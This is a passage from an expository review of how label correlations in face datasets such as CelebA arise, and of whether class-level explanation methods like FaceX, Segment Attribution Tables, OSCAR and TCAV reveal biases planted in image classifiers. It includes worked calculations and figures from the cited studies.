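Park and He also trained a model to predict Attractive from only the other 39 labels, and it was right for 79% of the test photographs. In separate models for each perceived sex, Smiling and Wearing Lipstick generally counted towards Attractive for female-perceived faces and against it for male-perceived ones. Chubby showed roughly the opposite pattern. None of these models processed photographs, so their explanations describe patterns in the labels.

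For the photographs, they used a ResNet-18 network that had already learned to recognise everyday objects, and trained only its last layer on CelebA. They divided the faces into four groups by the labels Male and Young, took the 64 with the highest Attractive scores in each group, and averaged their Grad-CAM maps:

| Group | Brightest areas |
|---|---|
| Young, female-perceived | Centre of the face, especially nose and mouth |
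| Older, female-perceived | Along the nose towards the mouth |
| Young, male-perceived | Forehead and mouth |
| Older, male-perceived | Upper forehead |

Park and He call this analysis exploratory. The maps describe only 64 selected faces per group and, like all Grad-CAM maps, show only location. Park and He emphasise the contrast between young women and older men, who differ in both age and sex. Only the last layer was trained on CelebA, so the maps may differ from those of a network trained entirely on faces.

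### Unreliable and rare labels

Inaccurate labels make the correlations between them less reliable. Wu and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 random CelebA photographs. They also found 5,068 pairs of CelebA images showing the same picture of a face, for example with different brightness, and checked whether the original labels matched within each pair.

| Label | New annotators disagree | CelebA labels differ between duplicates |
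|---|---|---|
| Male | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Wearing Lipstick | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| Smiling | 14.1% | 3.9% |
| Heavy Makeup | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| Attractive | 37.7% | 9.5% |
| Pointy Nose | 49.0% | 17.0% |
| High Cheekbones | 51.2% | 6.8% |

The new annotators agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 labels. For High Cheekbones, Pointy Nose and Oval Face, they agreed about as often as expected by chance. But Ramaswamy and colleagues, who judged the labels by looking through examples, classed High Cheekbones as reasonably consistent.

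For each of the 12 labels with good agreement, Wu and colleagues determined the correct answer for at least 500 photographs originally marked "yes" and at least 500 marked "no". Of the faces labelled Goatee, 57.4% had no goatee. The error rate was 43.4% for faces labelled Bald and 39.2% for faces labelled as having a beard. For Mouth Slightly Open, 20.9% of the "no" labels were wrong, compared with only 1.6% of the "yes" labels. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) A broader check in *MAAD-Face* (2020) is more reassuring. Three evaluators agreed with 85% of the CelebA labels they examined.

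Error rates among "yes" labels are high partly because some labels are rare. Only 2.3% of the faces are labelled Bald, so wrongly giving that label to about 1% of all faces is enough to make 43% of the Bald labels wrong. Cropping may explain other errors. In 55.8% of the photographs labelled Wearing Necklace, no necklace was visible in the cropped face. A classifier that receives only the crop has to predict these labels from something else, such as signs of gender.

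Labeling errors can raise or lower the correlation between two labels. Suppose two labels always agree and each applies to half the faces. If a random 10% of each label's answers were flipped independently, the correlation would drop from 1 to 0.64. But if an annotator ticked both Heavy Makeup and Wearing Lipstick because a face looked glamorous at a glance, the mistakes would coincide and could raise the correlation.

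Prabhu and colleagues found that, in CelebAMask-HQ's source photographs, every label except Male, No Beard and Young tended to be absent. *Through a fair looking-glass* (2022), like earlier work, leaves out labels such as Bald and Blurry, which apply to fewer than 5% of faces. Accuracy can be misleading when a label is rare. For older male-perceived faces, Park and He's network predicted Attractive with 92% accuracy, but its average precision, which measures how well it ranks faces labeled Attractive above the others, was only 0.40.

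Combinations of labels can be even rarer. By the calculation above, men with lipstick make up roughly 0.3% of the dataset, or a few hundred photographs. Using equal numbers of men and women would not solve this because, as Li and Abd-Almageed point out, the other labels would still be unevenly distributed between the sexes.

### Where the correlations come from

Park and He say their analysis cannot separate the possible causes, which include image selection, label definitions and annotators' habits. But for some pairs of labels, the main cause is fairly clear.

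No Beard and Goatee exclude each other by definition. But because goatees are rare, the correlation between the two labels would be only about −0.54 at the frequencies in Wu and colleagues' duplicates, even if no face carried both. Labels that exclude each other can therefore be less strongly correlated than labels linked by a habit, such as wearing lipstick.

*Anatomy* links Smiling and High Cheekbones, since a smile lifts the cheeks. But a smile doesn't move the bones, so a label that described bone structure would stay the same whether or not the person smiled. CelebA's annotators were far more consistent about High Cheekbones on duplicate pictures than Wu and colleagues' annotators were with each other. One explanation is that CelebA's annotators used a visible cue, such as raised cheeks. If so, part of the 0.683 comes from how those annotators understood the label. The consistency between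 duplicates is weaker evidence for this if the same person labelled both copies.

Custom explains most of the link between make-up and perceived gender, and the weaker link between neckties and men. These labels describe real differences in how celebrities present themselves, although an annotator who has already decided that a face is male may overlook light lipstick.

The selection of celebrities can strengthen such differences or create new ones. Liu and colleagues contrast CelebA's professional photographs with ordinary users' mobile phone snapshots. People probably wear more lipstick and more neckties for a professional photographer than at home. If film studios favour younger women but employ men of all ages, photographs of actors will also link youth with being female.

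The last source is the *annotators' judgement*. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that six labels depend on perceived gender: Young, Attractive, Arched Eyebrows, Bushy Eyebrows, Pointy Nose and Receding Hairline. They show men labelled Young who look older than women labelled not Young. Labelling like this would make Young more common among men, while a preference for young actresses would make it more common among women. The two effects could partly cancel, so a weak correlation between Young and gender doesn't prove that the labelling was even-handed. Of the faces labelled Arched Eyebrows, 92% are perceived as female, but we can't tell from this figure alone how much is due to the annotators' judgement and how much to the custom of shaping eyebrows.

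### Which correlations are bias?

Liu and colleagues describe the link between Attractive and Heavy Makeup neutrally, as a co-occurrence. In *Beyond Identity*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) call it a bias that Attractive faces are mostly young, female and made up, but they treat the opposition between No Beard and Goatee as a sign that the labels are good. They also list as a bias that most men in CelebA have beards, but most appear not to. In Wu and colleagues' duplicates, 4,488 faces are labelled Male and only 1,920 faces lack the label No Beard, so at most 43% of the men could have a beard. As with moustaches earlier, a beard reliably predicts the label Male, but not the reverse.

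Prabhu and colleagues blame both the annotators and the selection of images. Li and Abd-Almageed use the term "bias" most broadly, calling a dataset biased if a label is unevenly distributed between the sexes, whatever the reason. Park and He are more cautious and look for patterns that research on gender in the media would predict, rather than inferring bias from any single disparity.

The broad definition is convenient for measurement, but it would count the correlation between beards and being male as bias. Correlations that follow from anatomy or the labels' definitions shouldn't be called bias, because accurate labels on any natural collection of faces would contain them. Uneven judgement is the clearest case of bias, since annotators apply different standards to different people, and adding more photographs labelled the same way would not help. Selection is a bias relative to the people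 the classifier will be used on, so CelebA could be a fair sample of celebrities but a poor one of passport applicants. Correlations that come from custom are harder to categorize. Recording that most of the women wear lipstick is not a labelling error, but a gender classifier can still use the correlation as a shortcut.

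## Why do some classes get similar pictures, and what does that show?

Shende and colleagues drew class maps for seven CelebA labels. The maps for High Cheekbones and Smiling share most of their patterns, and the map for Male is the most distinctive. They attribute the overlap to the strong correlation between High Cheekbones and Smiling, and the distinctiveness of Male to its negative correlation with the other six labels. They conclude that class maps reveal dataset biases and can help people detect them.

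The similarity of the maps fits the two labels' correlation of 0.683. But seven labels form 21 pairs, and the paper comments only on this pair and the six that include Male. Shende and colleagues compared the maps by eye, without a measure of similarity. They did not plant a bias or alter faces to test whether the classifier uses one label's features to predict another. The pair is also a weak example of bias, because its correlation comes at least partly from anatomy.

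The argument works only if correlated labels lead to similar maps. A small calculation suggests that whether they do depends on how clearly each label shows in the picture.

### When a classifier borrows a cue

A classifier *borrows* a cue when it predicts one label partly from a cue for another. Suppose two labels each take the values +1 (yes) and −1 (no) equally often and have a correlation of $r$. The classifier has a cue $x$ that always equals label 1 and a cue $z$ that equals label 2 plus random noise with variance $s$. Label 1 might be Smiling, which the mouth shows clearly, and label 2 High Cheekbones, which shading on the cheeks shows less clearly.

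Least squares chooses the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. For label 1, it gives $x$ a weight of 1 and $z$ a weight of 0, since $x$ is already perfect. For label 2, call the weights $a$ (for $x$) and $b$ (for $z$). At the best fit, the remaining error has no correlation with either cue, which gives one equation for each:

$$a + rb = r \qquad\text{and}\qquad ra + (1+s)\,b = 1$$

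The solution is

$$a = \frac{rs}{1-r^2+s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad b = \frac{1-r^2}{1-r^2+s}$$

Each pair of weights can be treated as a class picture with two pixels. The cosine between two such pictures is 1 if they differ only in brightness and 0 if they have nothing in common. For $r = 0.683$, the results are:

| Noise $s$ | Weight on borrowed cue $x$ | Weight on own cue $z$ | Cosine with label 1's picture | Label 2 correct when the labels disagree |
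|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.842 | 0.13 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 0.445 | 0.348 | 0.79 | 39% |

(The last column assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution.)

The label correlation is the same in every row, but the pictures range from completely different to very similar. At $s = 1$, either cue alone predicts label 2 correctly on about 84% of faces, and both together do so on about 89%. Using the other label's cue therefore improves accuracy on average, but it causes mistakes on faces where the labels disagree.

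A weaker correlation can also produce the same similarity. If $r$ is only 0.3, a noise variance of about 3.9 again gives a cosine of 0.79. An auditor therefore can't infer the label correlation from the similarity of two pictures, or the similarity from the correlation, without knowing how clear the cues are.

The calculation also shows that a distinctive map for Male is compatible with heavy borrowing. If label 1 is Wearing Lipstick and label 2 is Male, with a correlation of −0.789 and $s = 1$, the weights for Male are −0.573 on the lipstick cue and 0.274 on its own cue, and the cosine is −0.90. The weights for Male depend even more on the other label's cue than those for High Cheekbones did, but here the borrowed cue counts against the label. The two labels would look alike in a heatmap that ignores signs, but like opposites in a picture that keeps them.

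This example is simplified, since real classifiers have many more than two cues and rarely use least squares. Even here, the cosine depends on the units used for the cues. It drops from 0.79 to 0.67 if each weight is multiplied by the typical size of its cue, as some attribution methods in effect do.

### The same effect in statistics and in trained models

Social scientists and epidemiologists call this problem *residual confounding*. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) gives the example of ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. In the paper's simulated data, the correlation between the two was 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure of temperature, left a correlation of 0.33.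 Some of the heat's effect was still attributed to ice cream, just as some of $z$'s effect is attributed to $x$.

Westfall and Yarkoni show that a larger sample only makes the false result more certain, so CelebA's size does not protect against borrowing. They also reported that false results are most common when the noise is moderate, but *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* lets the two measurements differ in reliability and finds that this peak is an artefact. This agrees with the formula above, in which the borrowed weight rises steadily with $s$.

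For images, the noise in a label's cue depends on the classifier as well as on the faces, because the classifier may have learned poor features for that label. Better training could therefore make two classes' pictures less alike, even on the same data. *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines* reports that the original training rule gave nearly the same maps for Mustache, Sideburns and Goatee, and likewise for Big Nose and Chubby. Training with either of two explicit loss functions, on the same photographs and labels, gave clearly different maps within each group.

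Clearer cues may not be the whole explanation, however. With cross-entropy loss, the F1 score for Mustache fell from 30.6% to 27.6%, even though its map became more distinct. With the other loss function, the score rose to 42.4%. The comparison of the maps is again by eye, but it is enough to show that label correlations alone don't determine how similar they are.

The top row of the table, where a model with a perfect cue doesn't use other correlated cues, is too optimistic for many neural networks. They usually learn by gradient descent on cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in answers it already gets right. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that a linear model trained this way can depend more on a shortcut than on a cue that is always right.

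In the simulation, the perfect cue had a size of 1. The shortcut had a size of 10 but agreed with the label in only about 90% of the 1,000 training examples. Another 298 features were noise. The model got every training example right, but its accuracy was below 40% on test examples where the shortcut was usually wrong.

The model learned the shortcut even though another cue predicted the label perfectly, because a small weight on a large feature already produces a confident score. It then used the noise to memorise the training examples in which the shortcut was wrong. Least squares would have put all the weight on the perfect cue. Puli and colleagues give hair colour in CelebA as a real example, since the visible colour settles the answer, yet classifiers still learn a shortcut. A class with a clear cue may therefore still not get a distinct picture.

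### Four causes of similar pictures

Borrowing is only one reason why two classes might get similar pictures:

| Cause | Example | What would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|
| The labels name one physical change | Smiling and High Cheekbones | Compare photographs of the same person with and without a smile, and see whether both labels change |
| Different cues are in the same place | Wearing Lipstick and Big Lips | Change the colour of the lips but not their shape, and see whether only one score changes |
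| The classifier borrows a cue | A skateboard recognised by its rider | Test pictures that have one label without the other |
| Averaging or scaling hides a difference | The same pattern at different strengths | Compare the single-image maps and the values before scaling |

Labels that name the same physical change *should* have similar pictures. *Decorrelating Semantic Visual Attributes by Resisting the Urge to Share* (Jayaraman, Sha and Grauman, 2014) distinguishes such labels from those that merely occur together. A classifier can reasonably use the same colour features for "red" and "brown". But if most of the furry animals in its training pictures are brown, it may learn to detect brown instead of fur.

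Their training method groups labels by meaning, encourages labels in the same group to use the same image features, and makes different groups compete for features. On bird species that were not in the training data, this raised mean average precision from 18.4% to 21.1%, and it also helped on two other datasets. Making every label share features, or every label compete for them, generally did no better than ordinary training. Whether two labels should share features depends on what the labels mean, which a class picture doesn't show.

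An auditor could check the High Cheekbones label by comparing CelebA's labels for different photographs of the same celebrity. If the label tends to appear when a person smiles and disappear when the same person doesn't, then High Cheekbones and Smiling mean nearly the same thing in this dataset, and the similar maps accurately reflect that.

The auditor could also study the faces that have only one of the two labels. If each label applies to about half the faces, a correlation of 0.683 implies that about 16% of the faces, or roughly 32,000 photographs, have only one. That is enough for a test, but many of these photographs may be mislabelled, because people judge cheekbones inconsistently.

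*Different cues in the same place* are a particular problem for attributes. Jayaraman and colleagues point out that each pixel in a photograph of objects normally belongs to one object, but that one object can be brown, round and shiny at once. On a face, the lips can provide evidence for Wearing Lipstick, Big Lips, Smiling and Mouth Slightly Open. Heatmaps for all four could cover the mouth even if the classifier used colour for the first, thickness for the second and the shape of the opening for the other two. Tsetlin class maps are less prone to this confusion because they keep colour.

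*Visual-TCAV* (2024) deals with this by giving each concept, meaning a property that people can name, such as "striped", a number as well as a map. The number measures how much the concept contributes to a class score. Two concepts found in the same part of an image have similar maps, but their contributions can be very different. Averaging a concept's contribution over many images, such as 200 images of zebras, gives a class-level figure. The contributions don't add up to the class score, because concepts can overlap or be correlated, as "car" and "wheel" are.

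### Borrowed cues in photographs of objects

In *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) studied *borrowed cues* in COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes with many labels per picture. Its training set has 2,209 pictures of skis with a person and only 29 of skis without one. In their example heatmaps for "skateboard", an ordinary classifier focused on the person. For the 20 labels that depended most on a companion label, this classifier's mean average precision was 66.2% on test pictures with the companion and 24.5% on those without it.

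Borrowing probably explains only part of this gap. Singh and colleagues note that skateboards without riders appear from more varied angles, which also makes them harder to recognise. Pictures without the companion are rarer too, and average precision tends to be lower for rare cases. Their best method, which reserves part of the network's features for objects without their usual companions, raised the 24.5% to only 28.8%.

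To find the dependent labels, they divided a label's average predicted probability on pictures with the companion by its average on pictures without it. This ratio can change when the two labels are swapped. Skis may depend on people while people don't depend on skis, just as label 2 depended on label 1 in the calculation but not the other way round. The similarity between two classes' pictures is the same in both directions, so it can't show which label depends on the other.

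Singh and colleagues also trained the network to reduce the overlap between the heatmaps of an object and its companion. Precision rose to 26.4% on images without the companion and fell to 64.9% on images with it. They did not use the method for attributes, because attributes have no well-defined outline. Overlap is a useful warning sign for a skateboard and its rider, which occupy different parts of the picture, but much less useful for a smile and high cheekbones, which both involve the cheeks.

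### Similarity that comes from averaging and scaling

Very different sets of heatmaps can have the same average, as in the watermarked horses example, so averaging can make two classes look alike even when none of their single-image heatmaps do. Scaling each class picture separately can then remove any remaining difference in strength, as with the proportional clause weights earlier.

Some attribution maps also contain a part that has no effect on the classifier's answers. If a network chooses one class per image with softmax, adding the same amount to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged:

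$$\frac{e^{y_c+\delta}}{\sum_k e^{y_k+\delta}} = \frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}$$

The same is true of adding one set of weights to every class in the last layer. For example, if two classes have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), their pictures have a cosine of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a cosine of 0.96. The pictures are now nearly the same, although the classifier's answers have not changed.

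Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, demonstrated the effect on a real network. They made two versions of its last layer that gave identical predictions for every image, and explained both with layer-wise relevance propagation. They tested the explanations on grids of pictures from different classes, and scored each version by the share of positive evidence that fell on the picture of the right class. One version scored 65.7% and the other 11.9%.

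Classifiers with separate yes/no outputs don't have this freedom, because raising every score would change some answers from "no" to "yes". The problem therefore doesn't apply to the usual CelebA classifiers. When Gairola and colleagues retrained the last layer with yes/no outputs, the scores for layer-wise relevance propagation rose sharply, in one case from 52% to 92%. (Grad-CAM did not improve consistently on ordinary networks.)

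In a Tsetlin machine that picks the class with the highest sum, as with softmax, adding the same amount to every class's score doesn't change the prediction. A clause with an equal positive weight for all ten digits would therefore appear on every class map without affecting any prediction. In the seven-label CelebA machine, such a clause could change the answers, because a positive sum means "yes". Comparing each map with the average map of all the classes would help to distinguish a pattern shared by two labels from one shared by all of them.

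### Shared features in ImageNet

*Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (2020) shows that similar classes can share evidence in VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. A snow leopard's face was evidence for both "snow leopard" and "tiger". But ImageNet classifiers normally choose one class per picture, so objects that appear together can count against each other's classes. In a picture of a scuba diver and a coral reef, the diver was evidence for "scuba diver" and against "coral reef", and the reef had the opposite effect.

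An earlier attempt to find features common to a whole class also points to sharing. Wu, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Global Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Concept Attribution*, created one faint pattern for each of 100 random ImageNet classes. Adding a class's pattern to its pictures disrupts the features that the network uses to recognise them, although people can hardly see the change. The researchers then added each pattern to pictures of the other 99 classes. Accuracy on pictures that had played no part in creating the patterns was:

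| Network | Unchanged pictures | With their own class's pattern | With another class's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 16.6% | 55.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 74.9% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| VGG-16 | 73.6% | 16.2% | 50.4% |

In ResNet-50, another class's pattern reduced accuracy by about 22 points, roughly a third of the drop caused by the class's own pattern. Wu, Su and colleagues suggest that similar classes, such as great white sharks and tiger sharks, share important feature detectors. This is plausible, but the figures are averages over all the other classes, so they don't show that similar classes lost more accuracy than dissimilar ones. Part of the loss could also occur with any carefully designed disturbance to a picture. Separating the results by similarity, and testing patterns of the same strength that target no class, would help settle both questions.

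## Do class summaries find a bias that was planted in the training data?

A planted bias gives an explanation a known answer to find. If experimenters plant a link between lipstick and gender, for example, a class summary for gender should rank the lips high. But a low rank would be ambiguous. The summary may have missed a cue that the classifier relies on, or the classifier may never have learned the cue, in which case the summary is right. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deal with this by measuring reliance before they look at any explanation. They take images that the classifier assigns to some other class, add the planted cue, and count how often the answer switches to the class that had the cue in training:

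$$\text{spurious score} = \frac{\text{images that switch to the cue's class}}{\text{images first assigned to another class}}$$

They treat a classifier as biased only if this score is above 0.85, and as normal only if it is below 0.1 for every cue in the study. It is easy to add a tag to an X-ray, but harder to add lipstick to a photograph of a man without changing anything else. Sarridis and colleagues, who planted biases in CelebA, did not measure reliance separately.

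### Planted face labels

Their method, FaceX, divides a face photograph into 19 regions. These are the skin, hair, nose, mouth, neck, clothing and background, the upper and lower lip, each eyebrow, eye and ear, and four accessories (eyeglasses, earrings, necklace and hat). It then works as follows:

1. Outline the regions in every test image. CelebAMask-HQ comes with hand-drawn outlines, and a segmentation model supplies them for other photographs.
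2. Make a Grad-CAM map $G_i$ for each image $i$, scaled to run from 0 to 1.
3. For each region $r$, with mask $M_{i,r}$, compute the *Intersection over Region*:

$$\mathrm{IoR}_{i,r} = \frac{\sum_{h,w} (M_{i,r})_{h,w}\,(G_i)_{h,w}}{\sum_{h,w} (M_{i,r})_{h,w}}$$

4. Average this value over the images that contain the region.
5. Rank the regions, and colour a schematic face accordingly.

Despite its name, the Intersection over Region is simply the mean attribution inside the region, the same quantity that Segment Attribution Tables use.

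To show what matters about a region, FaceX also cuts the images into small squares, adds up the attribution in the part of each square inside the region, and displays the squares with the highest totals. Sarridis and colleagues show the top 20 for each region they examine. When they planted a bias involving smiles, the squares from the mouth clearly showed smiles. This is informative because they had balanced the test faces, so only about half were smiling.

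They trained twelve classifiers, six for gender and six for age. For each one, they selected training photographs in which the target attribute and one other attribute went together 99% of the time. The table shows where FaceX ranked the region belonging to that other attribute:

| Planted attribute | Rank, gender classifier | Rank, age classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 1 | 1 |
| Wearing Lipstick | 1 | 1 |
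| Wearing Necklace | 2 | 1 |
| Blond Hair | 3 | 2 |
| Wearing Earrings | 5 | 1 |
| Eyeglasses | 6 | 3 |

The mean rank is 2.25, while a region placed at random among 19 would average 10. (Lipstick had a small advantage, because a high rank for either lip counted as a success.)

Sarridis and colleagues suspect that the classifiers, not FaceX, caused the worst results. The gender classifier for eyeglasses had only 3,114 training faces with glasses, and its top regions were the eyes, eyebrows and nose. The age classifier had 5,322 such faces, and eyeglasses ranked third among its regions. In the gender classifier for earrings, the lips ranked first. Women who wear earrings often wear lipstick too, and lipstick may be easier to learn than earrings. Both explanations are plausible, but confirming them would require a spurious score.

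### Ranks without a planted bias

A high rank is convincing only if the region would have ranked lower without the planted bias. Sarridis and colleagues also trained a gender classifier on CelebA without planting anything, and another on FairFace, a set of 108,000 faces designed to be balanced by gender and race. For both, they report the ranks of five regions whose attributes often accompany gender in CelebA. The second column below repeats the planted results, each from a different classifier:

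| Region | Planted in CelebA | CelebA, nothing planted | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lips | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| Necklace | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Earrings | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Hair | 3 | 18 | 16 |
| Skin | not tested | 7 | 7 |

For gender, planting a lipstick bias did not change the rank of the lips, because CelebA's own correlations had already put them first. Necklaces and earrings each moved up one place. Only hair changed much, from 18th to 3rd, so it is the paper's best evidence that FaceX responds to a planted bias. The mean rank of 2.25 makes the method look more sensitive than this comparison does.

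Sarridis and colleagues take the difference between CelebA and FairFace as a sign that FaceX detects CelebA's natural biases. Only the lips support this, ranking 1st for CelebA and 13th for FairFace. The other four regions rank similarly for both datasets, and earrings rank higher for FairFace. The FairFace heatmap was also bright on earrings, necklaces and eyeglasses, which Sarridis and colleagues interpret as a possible bias in that dataset.

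The low rank of hair in the CelebA classifier without a planted bias is also hard to interpret. The classifier may hardly use hair, or it may use only a small part of it, such as the hairline, and averaging over the whole region would then understate that part's importance.

The toolkit MAI-BIAS now includes FaceX. The FaceX report shown in MAI-BIAS's *Image explanations* contains the coloured face and the high-impact squares, but no second classifier for comparison. A user who sees bright lips therefore has no baseline for judging whether they are unusually bright.

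### Two planted attributes, race and mitigation

Sarridis and colleagues then planted two attributes at once in another twelve classifiers. The higher-ranked of the two regions had an average rank of 1.25, and the other averaged 6.67. Two randomly ranked regions would average 6.67 and 13.33, so both results are better than chance. But both regions ranked in the top three for only four of the classifiers. For a gender classifier with planted smiles and necklaces, one region ranked 1st and the other 12th.

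A likely reason is that the classifier gains little from learning about necklaces if smiling already predicts the answer in 99% of the training pictures. In that case, the explanation correctly ranks necklaces low, because the dataset contains a bias that the classifier didn't learn. Even a faithful explanation of a classifier is therefore a poor guide to the biases in its training data.

In a test with a 99% correlation between gender and race planted in FairFace, FaceX highlighted the skin. The high-impact squares mostly showed dark skin, which pointed to race rather than, for example, signs of a beard.

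The last experiment changed the classifier instead of the data. Sarridis and colleagues planted a correlation between blond hair and women, then trained one classifier normally and another with FLAC, a method for learning fair classifiers from biased data. The normally trained classifier's summary was bright on the hair and eyebrows, while the FLAC classifier's was much dimmer there. This is the hoped-for change, but the paper shows it only in a pair of heatmaps, without ranks or a measure of how much less the second classifier relied on hair.

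### Watermarks in varying amounts

Hinns and Martens varied the strength of a planted bias, which provides a baseline that most of the FaceX results lack. Using photographs of horses and zebras, they put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. The watermark's text varied, while its colour and size stayed the same. They trained a separate network for each proportion of watermarked zebras and made Segment Attribution Tables, which rank named parts of the image by mean attribution.

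The watermark stood out clearly in the tables once about 15% of the zebras in the training data had one. Accuracy was less sensitive to the bias. Hinns and Martens tested each network on the same photographs with and without watermarks, and accuracy stayed fairly stable until the proportion of watermarked zebras passed 25%. As the proportion rose from there to 100%, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the gap between the two accuracies grew from 3.6 to 50 points. At 100%, the network called every watermarked picture a zebra and every clean one a horse.

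All the tables came from the same watermarked test photographs, so differences in the watermark's visibility can't explain why its rank rose with its frequency in training. The result is relevant to real data because about 20% of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC are watermarked, which is in the range where the tables gave a clear sign of the bias and accuracy did not.

However, Hinns and Martens knew which bias to look for. They had replaced "neck" with "watermark" in the list of twelve segments, and every test photograph contained a watermark.

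Hinns and Martens ran a less artificial test with Biased Action Recognition, a dataset of six activities. Its training photographs show each activity in a typical setting, such as climbing on rock walls or diving underwater, and its test photographs show other settings. They trained one network on the biased photographs and another with some of the test photographs mixed in, along with random cropping and flipping. They then compared the networks' tables for climbing, diving and fishing.

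The person was the most important segment in only one of the six tables. The less biased network gave more weight to the person in all three activities, and generally less to rock, water and sea. This is the change we would expect from reducing the bias, although cropping and flipping may have contributed to it. A table can also give readers reason to suspect bias when no cue was planted. For example, "rock" ranking above "person" looks wrong to anyone who knows what climbing is. Common sense is less help with faces, because it is not obvious how much a gender classifier should use the mouth.

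### Comparing with a balanced classifier

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, make the comparison with a less biased classifier part of the method, which they call OSCAR. It uses three classifiers. For their CelebA experiment, these are:

- the classifier under test, which predicts hair colour and may use gender as a shortcut
- a reference classifier, which predicts hair colour after training on data balanced by gender
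- a gender classifier

For each, they rank the regions of every test image by attribution and take the median rank of each region. If the tested classifier uses gender, its ranking should resemble the gender classifier's more than the task of judging hair colour requires. A *partial correlation* measures this remaining resemblance. Let $r_{tg}$ be the correlation between the rankings of the tested and gender classifiers, $r_{tb}$ between the tested and balanced ones, and $r_{gb}$ between the gender and balanced ones. Then

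$$r_{tg\cdot b} = \frac{r_{tg} - r_{tb}\,r_{gb}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{tb}^2)(1-r_{gb}^2)}}$$

If $r_{tg}$ is 0.8, $r_{tb}$ is 0.7 and $r_{gb}$ is 0.5, the result is 0.45/0.62 ≈ 0.73, which would suggest a shortcut. If $r_{tg}$ were only 0.35, the result would be 0, because the balanced classifier would account for all of the resemblance.

Achara and colleagues report that their measures respond to the strength of the association in the training data and are stable when they retrain the networks. The auditor doesn't need to know where in the image the shortcut is, which is an advantage over a list of segments. But someone must name the suspected attribute, label it in the data, and train two more classifiers. The August 2026 follow-up, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, computes the partial correlations for each image and then groups the results. The groups can isolate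 a subset of images with a large share of the errors, but the method still requires labels for the suspected attribute.

### Bright regions that the classifier does not use

In all the tests so far, the experimenters already knew which cue to look for. Adebayo and colleagues asked what happens when the auditor doesn't know. They planted a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background, one at a time, in hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They then compared heatmaps from biased and normal classifiers, using the spurious score to confirm which classifiers were biased.

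Their measure of similarity runs up to 1 for identical pictures. They regard values above 0.75 as high and values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. When the test images contained the tag, they compared each heatmap with an ideal map that marked only the tag:

| Heatmap method | Bone age: biased | Bone age: normal | Dogs: biased | Dogs: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
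| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps marked the tag for the biased classifiers, as they should, but also for the normal classifiers, which did not rely on it. For dogs, the plain gradient map was even slightly closer to the ideal for the normal classifier than for the biased one. A heatmap can therefore highlight a conspicuous object whether or not the classifier uses it.

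This is a serious problem for class summaries, because averaging removes errors that vary from image to image but keeps an error that occurs in every image. It is also a reason to trust the watermark experiment more than a single table, because the rank in that experiment depended on the network's training data.

Even when the biased classifier relied on the blurred background, its maps had a similarity to the ideal of only 0.13 to 0.35. A blur has no distinct outline, and a segmentation model would be unlikely to name it.

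### When the auditor has no suspect

Adebayo and colleagues imitated an auditor who doesn't know about the tag by comparing the maps of biased and normal classifiers on images without it. For three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42. They conclude that the maps would not reveal the bias. This similarity is weak by their own scale, so the maps did differ. But an auditor usually has only one classifier and can't know what its maps would have looked like without the bias.

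TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. In the same tests, it detected the tag and the stripes when the user supplied them as concepts. When the user tested only ordinary concepts, such as the parts of the hand, the biased classifier looked like a normal one. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it also missed the blur.

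In a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Some had been warned about possible spurious cues and others had not. These are the median ratings of the biased classifier:

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
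| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but without a warning no group clearly rejected the biased classifier. With a warning, only the TCAV group did. In an older experiment, reported in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), fifty people used heatmaps to judge whether a network relied more on the picture or on a caption written across it. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

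Participants in both studies saw concept scores or explanations of single images, not region rankings like those of FaceX. A ranking saves people from looking through heatmaps, but it can't restore information that the heatmaps lack. Zhang, Torres Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, conclude from experiments that heatmaps don't contain enough information to explain a network's accuracy, the relationship between classes, or the effect of modifying an image. They also argue that the usual measures of heatmap quality rest on hidden assumptions and don't allow a fair comparison of methods.

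### When the cue is missing from the test images

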